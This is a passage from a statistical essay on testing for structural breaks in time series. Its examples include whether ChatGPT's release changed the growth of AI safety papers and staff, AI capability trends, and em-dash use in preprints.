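| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

They also tried a logistic curve, because Price had argued that science must eventually run short of people and money. It fitted the data for all publications worse than a single exponential did, and the data for the physical and technical sciences alone slightly better, although for those sciences a model with several exponential segments fitted far better than either.

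Science has grown exponentially for long periods, but the rate has changed between them. Even a small change matters over time. If publications had kept growing at 3.78% a year from 1952 to 2018, they would have multiplied by 12. They actually grew at 5.08% a year and multiplied by 26.

These results probably make growth look smoother than it was, because Bornmann and colleagues analysed the cumulative number of publications. A cumulative total cannot fall, and one unusual year changes it less than it changes the yearly count. For safety papers at the three conferences, the cumulative total grew by 172% in 2024, compared with 266% for the yearly count. Cumulative totals also have strong autocorrelation, since any error in one year remains in every later total. Bornmann and colleagues set autocorrelation aside because their model explained more than 99% of the variation, but a close fit doesn't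 show that the errors are independent. Some of the changes in rate may therefore be less certain than the close fit makes them seem.

The precedent is also a weak guide to the growth rate of a young field. The number of safety papers grew by 68% a year between 2019 and 2022, more than ten times as fast as science as a whole. Training alone could hardly produce that rate, because every three researchers would have to train two new ones each year. Most of the growth must have come from people who moved into safety from other fields or wrote more papers. The number who move in need not be proportional to the size of the safety field, and could depend on the much larger number of machine-learning researchers and how interesting they find safety in a given year.

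There is some evidence that outsiders have become more important. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a known connection to a safety organisation or a funder of safety research. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The true numbers are somewhat higher, because the check covered only a fixed list of organisations and missed some connections, but the fall from more than half to about a sixth is large.

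Another weakness is that the forecast is sensitive to the small early counts. If the conferences had accepted 12 safety papers in 2019 instead of 9, the exponential fitted to 2019–2022 would predict 119 papers for 2024. With 6 papers in 2019, it would predict 207. Leaving out 2019 lowers the forecast to 85. A classifier could easily misjudge three papers, and a forecast should not depend on so small a difference.

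Growth at these rates also has to slow down eventually. The share of safety papers grew by about 36% a year from 2019 to 2022. If that continued, every accepted paper would be a safety paper by about 2037. This limit is a strong objection to extending the trend to 2035, but a weak one to extending it to 2024, when the share was only 4.2%.

The hardest problem is that earlier events helped create the trend. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 may have drawn researchers into safety. If we extend the trend from those years, we assume that events of similar importance would have kept happening. The baseline then describes a world in which something else took ChatGPT's place, and the comparison measures how much larger ChatGPT's effect was than that of a typical earlier event. Estimating what would have happened with no new language models at all requires a lower baseline, which we cannot get from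 these data.

An exponential is still a better default than a straight line for a small field that is growing quickly. But the growth rate is estimated from a few noisy years, and a forecast without an interval doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

A baseline is easier to agree on if someone chose it before the event. This has rarely happened for AI safety, but Stephen McAleese, who compiled the staff series, published a forecast in September 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) fitted an exponential curve to the first edition of that series. The curve grew by 28% a year and reached about 1,000 researchers by 2028.

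McAleese published the post on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and kept editing its lists until February 2023. The growth curve almost certainly predates ChatGPT, because the table behind it still shows 30 researchers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had lowered both figures elsewhere in the post on 29 September.

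*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) compares the old curve with new data from three years later. It puts the curve's value for 2025 at 484 FTEs, which is consistent with the original forecast, since three more years of 28% growth give 1,015 in 2028. The new count was 620, corrected to 604 after a reader pointed out that one organisation was listed twice. The field was therefore 25–28% larger than forecast, but this alone does not show that ChatGPT caused the difference.

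Most of the gap between the curve's value of 484 researchers in 2025 and the corrected count of 604 already existed in 2022. At 28% growth a year, 484 in 2025 corresponds to 231 in 2022, but the main estimate in McAleese's 2022 post, after his edits, was 277. The 2022 value is lower because the list behind the curve was shorter and the curve did not pass exactly through the last data point. Starting from 277, the same growth rate gives 581 for 2025, and the corrected count is only 4% higher.

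The lists of organisations also differ. By the founding dates and staff numbers in the 2025 post, the 604 FTEs divide as follows:

| Organisations | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| In the 2022 growth model | 195 |
| Founded by 2022 but missing from the model | 166 |
| Founded from 2023 to 2025 | 243 |
| Total | 604 |

Without the organisations that the model missed, the count is 438, which is below the forecast. That is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because the 2022 model included 50 researchers from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and the 2025 list has no such entry. Adding 50 brings the total to 488, almost exactly the forecast, although the match is partly luck. Some of those 50 researchers may work at the organisations we removed. The 2022 search would probably also have missed some of the organisations founded later, and removing those would lower the figure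 again.

The revised list can therefore explain the whole gap, though ChatGPT may still have affected staff numbers. In 2022, McAleese put the number of technical researchers at between 99 and 558. That range is too wide because he added up the lower and upper limits for every organisation, but a gap of 120 FTEs is still small compared with the uncertainty in the 2022 starting point.

The number of organisations did grow faster than his 2022 model predicted. The model projected 40 by 2029, but the 2025 list has more than 60 that were still active. More than 40 remain even after removing those that existed by 2022 but were missing from the model. Two-thirds of the organisations founded since 2023 have five FTEs or fewer, so they increase the number of organisations much more than the number of staff. A more thorough search in 2025 could also have found more small groups.

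Even a forecast made in advance can't fully show what would have happened without ChatGPT, because other unexpected events can also affect growth. McAleese expected the trend to continue partly because funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had been rising and would probably keep rising. Six weeks later FTX collapsed, and the Future Fund lost its money. If this reduced hiring and ChatGPT increased it, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the field would have grown as forecast even though both events affected it.

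Group forecasts are another possible baseline, because forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how many papers on AI safety, interpretability or explainability would appear on arXiv. For the six months from December 2020, the forecast in *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* was 287, and the actual number was 260. A second question with the same title (2021) covered the two years from February 2021 and closed in April 2021. Its median forecast was 1,464, with half of the forecast probability between 1,184 and 1,763, and the actual number was 1,211.

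Both forecasts were too high, by 10% and 21%. Forecasters who knew the earlier trend expected faster growth than occurred. The two-year period ended less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so it provides almost no evidence about ChatGPT's effect. If the period had ended a year later, a result close to the forecast could have hidden a real acceleration.

A third Metaculus question (2020) covers the total from 2021 through 2026, and its latest estimate is 7,121. Forecasters could revise their answers until February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so that estimate cannot serve as a baseline. Once the final count is available, after the end of 2026, the forecast from November 2022 could be used instead.

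## How is a break tested at a date fixed in advance?

A prediction interval checks one year at a time, but an event that changed the field's growth should affect every year after it. If we know beforehand when the change should appear, we can test all the later years together. The standard method is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow.

### The Chow test

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. For a growth series, this is the question of whether one line on the log scale can describe the years before and after the event. The test has three steps:

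1. Fit one line to the logarithms of all the counts and add up the squared errors, which are the squared distances of the observations from the line. Call the sum S_all.
2. Split the series at the chosen date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared errors for each. Call the sums S_before and S_after.
3. Calculate how much the second line improved the fit, compared with the scatter that remains.

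Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so an improvement alone proves nothing. The formula takes this into account:

F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / k] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k)]

n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, two in this case (a height and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining scatter. If nothing changed at the date, F should be around 1. We reject the null hypothesis if F exceeds the critical value from the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

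Suppose we expect the response to ChatGPT to begin with the papers accepted in 2023. For safety papers at the three large conferences, one line through 2019–2025 leaves squared errors of 0.572. Separate lines leave 0.163 for 2019–2022 and 0.060 for 2023–2025, so:

F = [(0.572 − 0.163 − 0.060) / 2] / [(0.163 + 0.060) / 3] = 2.35

The 5% critical value is 9.55 and the p-value is 0.24, so the test finds no break. The critical value is high because fitting two lines to seven observations requires estimating four parameters, which leaves only three degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter.

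### When few observations follow the event

A second line fits any two observations perfectly, and we cannot fit one to a single observation. For such cases there is a predictive version of the test. We fit a line only to the earlier observations, extend it, and check whether the later ones are too far away from it:

F = [(S_all − S_before) / m] / [S_before / (n₁ − k)]

There are n₁ earlier observations and m later ones. When m = 1, the test is equivalent to checking whether the later observation falls inside the prediction interval.

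We can use it to compare 2024 and 2025 with the trend from 2019 to 2023. This treats 2024 as a date fixed in advance, but only for illustration. We actually noticed 2024 because of its jump, so we can't take the p-value at face value.

The line for 2019–2023 leaves squared errors of 0.1692, and the line through all seven years leaves 0.5720:

F = [(0.5720 − 0.1692) / 2] / [0.1692 / 3] = 3.57

The critical value is again 9.55, and the p-value is 0.16. The test does not reject a constant trend, even though the counts for 2024 and 2025 were 2.2 and 2.6 times what the trend predicted. (With exactly two later observations, both versions of the test give the same F.)

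The two large misses are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. Both forecasts use the same estimated slope, so if that slope is too low, both years will exceed their forecasts. The forecast errors have a correlation of 0.58. Someone who treated the old trend as exactly known and the two misses as independent would get an F of 13.8 and claim a significant break.

The test also assumes that the scatter is the same before and after the date. This is doubtful here because the early counts are smaller, and chance has a larger percentage effect on small counts. If the early years do have more scatter, the test overestimates the scatter in the later years and could miss a real break.

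### Interrupted time series regression

The Chow test checks for a change in the level and the slope together. Interrupted time series regression fits the break equation and estimates c, the jump at the event, and d, the change in the growth rate, each with its own interval. If the equation includes both terms, it fits the same two lines as the Chow test, and testing whether c and d are both zero gives the same F statistic. Zivot (2003) explains this equivalence in *Lectures on Structural Change*.

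With 2024 as the first affected year, the estimate of c for the conference papers is 0.80, a jump to 2.2 times the old trend, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.90. The estimate of d is 0.15, with an interval from −0.94 to 1.25. The data are therefore compatible with a large jump or no jump, and with much faster or much slower growth.

Analysts should choose the expected shape of the effect, including any lag, before they look at the outcome. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list several shapes, including a jump, a change of slope, a change of slope after a lag, and an effect that wears off. For the Italian smoking ban, they assumed a sudden drop with no lag, so they left out the term for a change of slope. They found that hospital admissions fell by 11%.

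The conference papers show why the shape has to come first. We can fit three reasonable shapes to the same seven counts:

| Assumed effect | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2024 and a new growth rate | 2.2 times the old trend, growth from 72% to 101% a year | 0.16 |
| Jump in 2024 only | 2.4 times the old trend | 0.04 |
| Faster growth after 2023 only | Growth from 76% to 185% a year | 0.08 |

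An analyst who tried all three and published only the second would report a significant break. Leaving out the slope term is legitimate if the analyst had a reason beforehand to expect a one-time jump. But if ChatGPT made more young researchers want to work on safety, we would expect a lasting change in growth, and the version that allows for one is not significant.

### Correcting for autocorrelation

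All these p-values assume independent errors. Several methods try to correct for autocorrelation:

- Newey–West standard errors leave the fitted lines unchanged. They recalculate the uncertainty from how closely errors a few periods apart resemble each other.
- The Prais–Winsten method estimates the correlation ρ between neighbouring errors, subtracts ρ times the previous value from each value, and fits the lines again.
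- ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) describe each observation in terms of earlier observations and earlier random shocks. They can also model the changes between periods instead of the values themselves. The random walk with drift is a simple ARIMA model.

In *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) recommend ARIMA models when a series has seasonal patterns or autocorrelation that the usual regression doesn't handle well.

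The choice of method can decide whether a result is significant. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) analysed 155 months of hospital admissions for severe pneumonia among young children in Kenya, where a new vaccine arrived in early 2011. It used ARMA models, which are ARIMA models without the option of modelling changes between successive observations.

| Method | Estimated reduction in pneumonia | 95% interval |
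|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.0% | 11.5% to 39.8% |
| Newey–West | 27.0% | 6.4% to 43.1% |
| ARMA | 27.9% | 5.1% to 45.2% |
| Prais–Winsten | 26.4% | −2.2% to 47.0% |

The estimates are nearly identical, but only the Prais–Winsten interval includes zero. Bottomley and colleagues could not say which interval was most appropriate, even with almost thirteen years of monthly data.

The corrections work less well on short series, because they have to estimate the autocorrelation from very little data. In simulated series of 20 or 50 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 84% of the time with no correction. Prais–Winsten raised this to 88%, but ARMA lowered it to 81% and Newey–West to 74%.

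Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series with as few as six observations. For series with fewer than 12, they recommend ordinary regression with no correction for autocorrelation. Testing for it first does not help, because the usual test (Durbin–Watson) never detected it in series that short. With 24 observations, the test detected even a very strong autocorrelation of 0.8 only 26% of the time.

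Most yearly series on AI safety are about this short. Ordinary regression is the least bad option for them, but its intervals are still too narrow if the errors are autocorrelated. The p-value of 0.04 for a jump in 2024 could easily be too low for this reason alone.

### Em-dashes after ChatGPT

Czuma (2026) had far more data and fixed the break date in advance, but still had trouble with the response lag. His paper, *em—ergence of the em—dash*, tested the popular belief that chatbots overuse the em-dash. He checked whether the Discussion section of each of 69,632 health research preprints, posted on medRxiv from 2020 to 2025, contained an em-dash. His plan, which he registered publicly before running the analysis, set the break at 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. It defined an increase of at least 5 percentage points as substantial, 2 to 5 points as moderate and less than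 2 as trivial.

The share of preprints with an em-dash rose from 4.23% before the release to 11.58% after it, an increase of 7.35 points. But the yearly shares show no sudden change at the release:

| Year | Share with an em-dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |

The plan also included an interrupted time series regression on 24 quarters. It used the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a share p, because a share cannot rise above 100%. Before the release, the slope was 0.010 per quarter, not significantly different from zero. After the release, the slope was higher by 0.199 (95% interval 0.178 to 0.220), so the odds of finding an em-dash grew by about 23% a quarter. Czuma does not describe a correction for autocorrelation between quarters, so the interval may be too narrow, but a wider interval would probably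 still exclude zero.

The estimated level change was −0.80, which would mean that the share of preprints with em-dashes fell by about half when ChatGPT came out, from roughly 4% to 2%, but no such fall occurred. According to Czuma, the share stayed near 4% for about three quarters and then began to rise. The regression fits a single straight line to the whole period after the release, and that line has to start too low to match the steep rise of 2024 and 2025.

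The two coefficients together give a rough estimate of the lag. A line that starts 0.80 below the old trend and gains 0.199 on it each quarter takes 0.80 / 0.199 = 4.0 quarters to catch up. The rise therefore became visible about a year after the release, though the plan assumed no lag. Starting the slope change three or four quarters later in the model would probably have made the false drop much smaller. But choosing that lag now would mean fitting it to the data, so a fair test would fix it in advance and use another collection of papers.

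The lag also means that a study ending earlier would have found a smaller effect. Based on the published counts, the increase over the period before ChatGPT would have been 0.1 points with data to the end of 2023 and 2.0 points with data to the end of 2024. On the same registered scale, the first increase would have been trivial and the second moderate, while the increase in the full data is substantial.

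Polishing a Discussion section with a chatbot takes minutes, but the effect took about a year to appear. Producing a new safety paper takes far longer, so a normal count of safety papers in 2023 would be very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT affected the field.

Some behaviour can respond much faster. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) uses weekly data from the programming forum Stack Overflow, covering one year before and one year after ChatGPT's release. In that data, users who had mostly asked questions asked fewer after the release and gave more answers. Programmers could ask ChatGPT instead of the forum from the day it came out, so one year of data may be enough to detect the change. The same window would have ended just as the rise in em-dashes began.

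### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result means the data fit poorly with three assumptions taken together, any of which could be wrong: nothing changed at the date, the baseline had the right form, and the errors had the properties the test requires.

The baseline matters as much here as it does for prediction intervals. If we run the predictive test on the conference counts instead of their logarithms, F rises from 3.57 to 282, and the p-value falls from 0.16 to 0.0004. The test on raw counts rejects growth by a fixed number of papers a year, but it doesn't test whether growth by a fixed percentage continued.

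The way researchers select their data can also distort the baseline. Kim and colleagues classified users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release, counting someone as a question-asker if they wrote at least ten posts that year and at least 80% were questions. Some of these people would have had an unusual year and returned to a more even mix in the next one. Because the classification period ends at ChatGPT's release, this could create a break exactly then, in the same direction as the change Kim and colleagues found.

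A gradual change can also look like a break. In an invented eight-year series with no noise and no event, yearly growth, in log units, increases by the same amount every year. A Chow test at the exact midpoint gives an F of 40, compared with a critical value of 6.94. F falls to 20.9 when the date moves one year either way, and to 7.0 when it moves two years. The test rejects at every date that leaves at least two observations on each side, so an event at any of those dates would seem to have caused a break.

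The Chow test can also indicate a break at the wrong date when the series has a real break elsewhere. Zivot simulated 200 observations with a jump after the 100th, and the test gave an F statistic of 377 at the correct date. It also gave 13 when he placed the break a quarter of the way through the series and 11 at three-quarters, both far above the critical value of about 3.

For the conference papers, a model with a jump in 2024 leaves squared errors of 0.18, while a smooth curve with the same number of coefficients leaves 0.34. The rise therefore looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration, but we chose the date of the jump after seeing the data, and seven observations are too few to settle the question.

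Even a sudden break at exactly the expected time may have a cause other than the event being tested. FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a test on yearly data cannot separate their effects.

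## How is a break found and dated when its date is unknown?

The Chow test needs a date chosen beforehand. If we have no such date, or want to know whether we would find the event's date from the data alone, we can test every possible date and see where the evidence for a break is strongest. Testing many dates makes it more likely that one will show a break by chance, so the search needs a higher critical value than a test of one date.

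### Searching every date

The economist Richard Quandt proposed this search in 1960, and Donald Andrews published critical values for it in 1993. The Quandt–Andrews test has three steps:

1. Set aside the dates near both ends of the series, usually the first and last 15%.
2. Calculate the Chow test's F statistic at every remaining date.
3. Take the largest F and compare it with a critical value for the largest of many, not for a single one.

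Zivot gives these critical values for F multiplied by the number of coefficients that can change. If one coefficient can change and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, the 5% critical value is 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. A result of 8.85 at a fixed date would have a p-value of 0.003. Someone who searched all the dates but still used 3.84 would wrongly find a break in about 40% of long series that have none. If ten coefficients can change, the critical value is 27.03 for a search and 18.3 for a fixed date.

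Moving the break date by one period moves only one observation across the break, so neighbouring dates give nearly the same F. The penalty is therefore smaller than it would be if each date were an independent test.

Near the ends of the series, F depends mostly on chance because a line through two or three observations can have almost any slope. If we included every date, the critical value would keep rising as the series got longer, and the test would become worse at finding breaks in the middle. But leaving out the ends means the test can't find a very recent break. In a yearly series from 2010 to 2025, 15% is 2.4 observations, so the new growth rate must have begun by 2023 for the test to detect it.

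Andrews's values also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, but the break equation includes time as one of them. One solution is to test the yearly changes in the logarithm, because a break in slope becomes a shift in their average. Another is to simulate many series with no break, run the same search on each to find its largest F, and use as the critical value the F that only 5% of the series exceed.

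For safety papers at the three large conferences from 2019 to 2025, each line needs at least two observations, which leaves four possible dates:

| First year of the second line | Squared errors left | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.193 | 2.94 |
| 2022 | 0.198 | 2.84 |
| 2023 | 0.223 | 2.35 |
| 2024 | 0.169 | 3.57 |

The largest F is below 9.55, the critical value for a date fixed in advance, so it must also be below the higher critical value for a date found by searching. The four results are so similar that they give little evidence of when a break would have happened. The best date, 2024, is the last one the search allows.

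### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to series with more than one break. Their method fits a separate line to every possible segment of the series and calculates its squared errors. For each number of breaks, it then finds the dates that give the smallest total error across the segments. Every segment must have a minimum length, often 15% of the series, because otherwise the method could mistake a few unusual observations for a new trend.

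This minimum can limit which breaks the method finds. In a monthly series from January 2010 to September 2026, a 15% minimum is 30 months. That would rule out the break in arXiv submissions that Contaldi found at the turn of 2026. Without that break, he would have had no reason to move his earlier one to mid-2022.

More breaks always improve the fit, so we also need a rule for when to stop. One option is to test for each additional break in turn. Another is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for every coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is:

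BIC = n · log(S / n) + p · log(n)

Here S is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients, counting each break date as one coefficient. We choose the number of breaks that gives the lowest BIC.

This rule fails badly with very few observations. For the seven counts of safety papers, BIC is −13.6 with no break, −16.3 with a break in 2024, and −27.1 with breaks in 2021 and 2024. The last model has the lowest BIC even though it uses eight coefficients to describe seven numbers. A lower BIC is not evidence of a break in a series this short.

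### CUSUM and Bayesian models

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test forecasts each observation from a line fitted to all the earlier ones, divides each forecast error by its expected size, and keeps a running total of the results. If nothing changes, positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero and may cross a boundary that a stable series would cross only 5% of the time. The crossing comes some time after the break, so it doesn't show when the break happened. Zivot also notes that the test essentially detects only changes in level. For the safety papers, the total is negative until 2023 and reaches 1.2 in 2025, when the boundary is about 6.4.

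Bayesian changepoint models give a probability for every possible break date. We start with a prior probability for each date, and usually for no break, then raise the probability of the dates that make the observed data more likely. If we assume exactly one break in the safety papers, treat the four dates as equally likely beforehand, and compare only the best-fitting lines, the probabilities are about 24% for 2021, 22% for 2022, 15% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. This shows the uncertainty about the date more clearly than a single best estimate. But the four probabilities add up to 100% only because we assumed that there was a break. If the model also allowed for no break, the answer would depend heavily on the prior probability of no break, because there are so few data.

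### Detecting a break and dating it

We can be sure that a series broke without knowing when. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, studied how often the usual 95% confidence interval, which Bai developed, contains the true date. They expressed the size of a break relative to the noise and the length of the series. For a series of 100 observations with a jump in the middle, their results correspond to the following:

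| Size of the jump, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that a test detects it | Chance that the 95% interval contains the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 86% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 93% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 94% |

A jump of 0.8 standard deviations is almost certain to be detected, but the interval for its date misses the true date about three times as often as it should. The method for calculating the interval assumes that the break is large enough for its existence to be beyond doubt. In Elliott and Müller's example of US economic growth, with 45 years of quarterly data, the average annual growth rate would have to change by more than 3.5 percentage points before the interval became reasonably accurate.

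Their alternative tests each date separately. To test March 2020, for example, we allow for a break there and check whether the data still show one at another date. If they do, we reject March 2020; otherwise we keep it. The dates we keep form the confidence set, which may have gaps. Because each test allows for a break of any size at the date being tested, the set is reliable for small breaks too.

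Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, confirmed that Elliott and Müller's sets contain the true date about as often as they should, but found them quite wide even for large breaks. Elliott and Müller's method also handles only one break. Eo and Morley instead keep every date whose likelihood is close enough to that of the best date. In their simulations, the resulting sets were shorter and still contained the true date often enough. The sets became shorter still when Eo and Morley analysed American output and consumption together, because two series that break at the same time carry more information about the date than one.

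Even the single best estimate of a break's date can be misleading. The usual method picks the date that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Baek (2021), in *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models*, tested it on 2,000 simulated series of 100 observations, in which average growth fell by about a third of a standard deviation after the 30th. The estimates clustered at the true date and at the very beginning and end of the series.

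The pile-ups occur because an average of one or two observations can be far from the true average by chance. Splitting off a few unusual observations at one end can then improve the fit more than splitting the series at a small but real break. Setting the ends aside doesn't solve this, because the estimates then pile up at the edges of the remaining range. With 20% set aside at each end, the pile-ups were even larger. Baek instead gives dates near the ends less weight. For growth in American output, this method dated the break to the early 1970s across several sample periods, while the usual method's estimates ranged from 1952 to 2000.

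A best date at the edge of the search range, such as 2024 for the safety papers, is suspect. The counts clearly jump that year, but the search would often return an edge date even if the real change had happened earlier or not at all.

### Curves and random walks

Like the Chow test, these methods can mistake a gradual acceleration for a break, and they also give the false break a date. If the yearly growth rate rises by the same amount every year, two straight lines fit the logarithms best when each covers half the period, so the search puts the break in 2015 with data from 2010 to 2020, and in 2018 with data from 2010 to 2026.

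We can therefore test whether a break is real by repeating the search as new data arrive. The estimated date should settle if the break is real, but keep moving later if growth is accelerating smoothly.

A test can also report a break date when there is only random drift. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the effect of one variable on another changed slightly at random with each observation. The largest F statistic for a break was 113, at observation 77, although nothing special happened there. When the relationship stayed constant, the largest F was 2.87.

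A random walk with drift causes a similar problem in a growth series, because a few large shocks in the same direction can make a bent line fit better than a straight one. Hansen considers tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends one of the main advances in this area. These tests need long series, because a random walk can look nearly the same as a trend with one or two breaks over a short period.

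### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a break in the best score achieved so far, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record. Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible meeting points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

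The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a straight one. These figures imply that the bend reduced the squared errors by about 40%, equivalent to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 9.1. That is far above 3.84 and slightly above 8.85, but neither critical value applies here, because 3.84 doesn't account for the search for the break date and 8.85 is for a different kind of break. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few models, but not how often steady progress would produce a similar bend by chance.

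The date is much less certain than the acceleration, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch connects the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but the first of these came out in September 2024, just after the interval ends.

The requirement that the two lines meet may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and faster growth afterwards. Lines that have to meet can't include a jump, so the steeper one has to start early to reach the higher scores. A later Epoch AI update, using data from September 2026, shows this by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning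 models appeared.

A smooth acceleration could also have produced the April date. The middle of the period Epoch first analysed is December 2023, well inside the interval. Epoch did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential curve at that stage, and Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that "real accelerations might be more continuous".

The 2026 report compared a straight line, a line with a break at whatever date fitted best, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five smooth curves. Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. Separate lines for the two kinds of model did best on three of four measures of AI ability. Several smooth curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence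 that it was sudden. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The latest figures fit a lasting change of slope better than a growth rate that keeps rising. In the September 2026 update, the reasoning models' scores rose along a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for the other models. If progress had kept accelerating at the earlier pace, the rate should by then have been well above the 15.5 points estimated from data up to 2025. The update divided the models by type instead of searching for a break date, which avoids the problem of searching but assumes that the type of model is what matters.

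The second claim comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold a year.

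METR got these numbers by fitting one constant growth rate to each of three overlapping periods, not by searching for a break. It started one period in 2023 because both its old and new task sets have data from then on. We would expect doubling times to be shorter in later periods if there was a break in 2024, but also if there was a break in 2023 or if growth accelerated smoothly. The estimate for the shortest period is the least certain because it uses the fewest models.

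The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks, and changing the tasks shortened this estimate by a fifth. The estimate since 2019 stayed the same. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 and now puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. The doubling time for the whole series, 196 days, is outside that interval, which supports faster recent growth but doesn't establish when it began.

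Epoch searched METR's data for a break using the same method as for its own index, and found one in October 2024, with growth about 40% faster afterwards. That is half a year later than the break it found in its own index. Such dates are uncertain enough that the two are compatible, but they aren't independent confirmations, because both series measure many of the same models.

### A scan of every year

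An analyst can report the result for every possible date, not just the best one. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) does this for the share of scientific papers with a single author, which had been falling for decades. It uses a database of more than 300 million works in 26 fields to estimate how much the slope changed at each possible cutoff year.

With a cutoff of 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, the slope increased in 23 fields, and the increase was statistically significant in 22 of them. The scan also found significant increases at earlier cutoffs, when the decline was already slowing, so the 2022 result alone is not strong evidence that something changed that year.

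Matsui's case for 2022 relies on a stricter criterion, whether the share actually rose after the cutoff. It rose in 11 fields with a 2022 cutoff, and in at most three with any earlier one. This is better evidence, but a decline that slows gradually will also turn into a rise at some point, and the latest cutoffs will be the first to show it. However, Matsui reports that in a different kind of analysis the decline was getting faster until it stopped abruptly. That is hard to reconcile with a decline that had been slowing for years, so the result seems to depend on how he modelled the earlier trend.

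The rise also depends on which journals and other venues the data include. Among venues that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline in the share of single-author papers slowed sharply but did not turn into a rise. In engineering, the field with the largest change, limiting the data to these venues reduced the increase in slope from 2.5 to 0.65 percentage points a year. Part of the apparent reversal therefore comes from venues entering or leaving the database.

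Matsui took the 2022 date from ChatGPT's release and used the scan of other years to see how unusual 2022 was. Because he did not use the scan to choose the date, he does not need a critical value for the largest result. The earlier years do need to be comparable, and those in which the decline was already slowing are a demanding comparison. Publication lags also blur the timing, but the change was largest for preprints, which appear soonest after they are written, as we would expect if the response began around the time of the release.

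## What goes wrong when the event is chosen after seeing the data?

People test for a break at the release of ChatGPT because they have already seen the number of safety papers rise steeply after it. Even if an analyst runs only that one test, the usual critical value is too low, because it is valid only for a date fixed in advance and this date was chosen partly from the data. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1980s, when they disagreed over whether the crash of 1929 and the oil crisis of 1973 had changed the growth of the American economy.

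### The great crash and the oil shock

The dispute began over whether recessions do lasting damage. They do if output follows a random walk with drift, in which case economists say the series has a unit root, but the loss is temporary if output returns to a trend line. Earlier tests had mostly failed to rule out a unit root in American data.

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) argued that those tests went wrong because they did not allow for rare changes in the trend. He allowed one change in the trend's level or slope, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973. With this change, he rejected a unit root for most series and concluded that these two events were the only shocks with lasting effects. He took both dates from history, so he used critical values for a fixed date.

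*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) replied to an early version of this work. Christiano wrote that in practice "one never selects a date to test for a break without prior information" about the data. Even a researcher who has looked at only a few dates may have chosen them on the advice of someone who looked at all of them.

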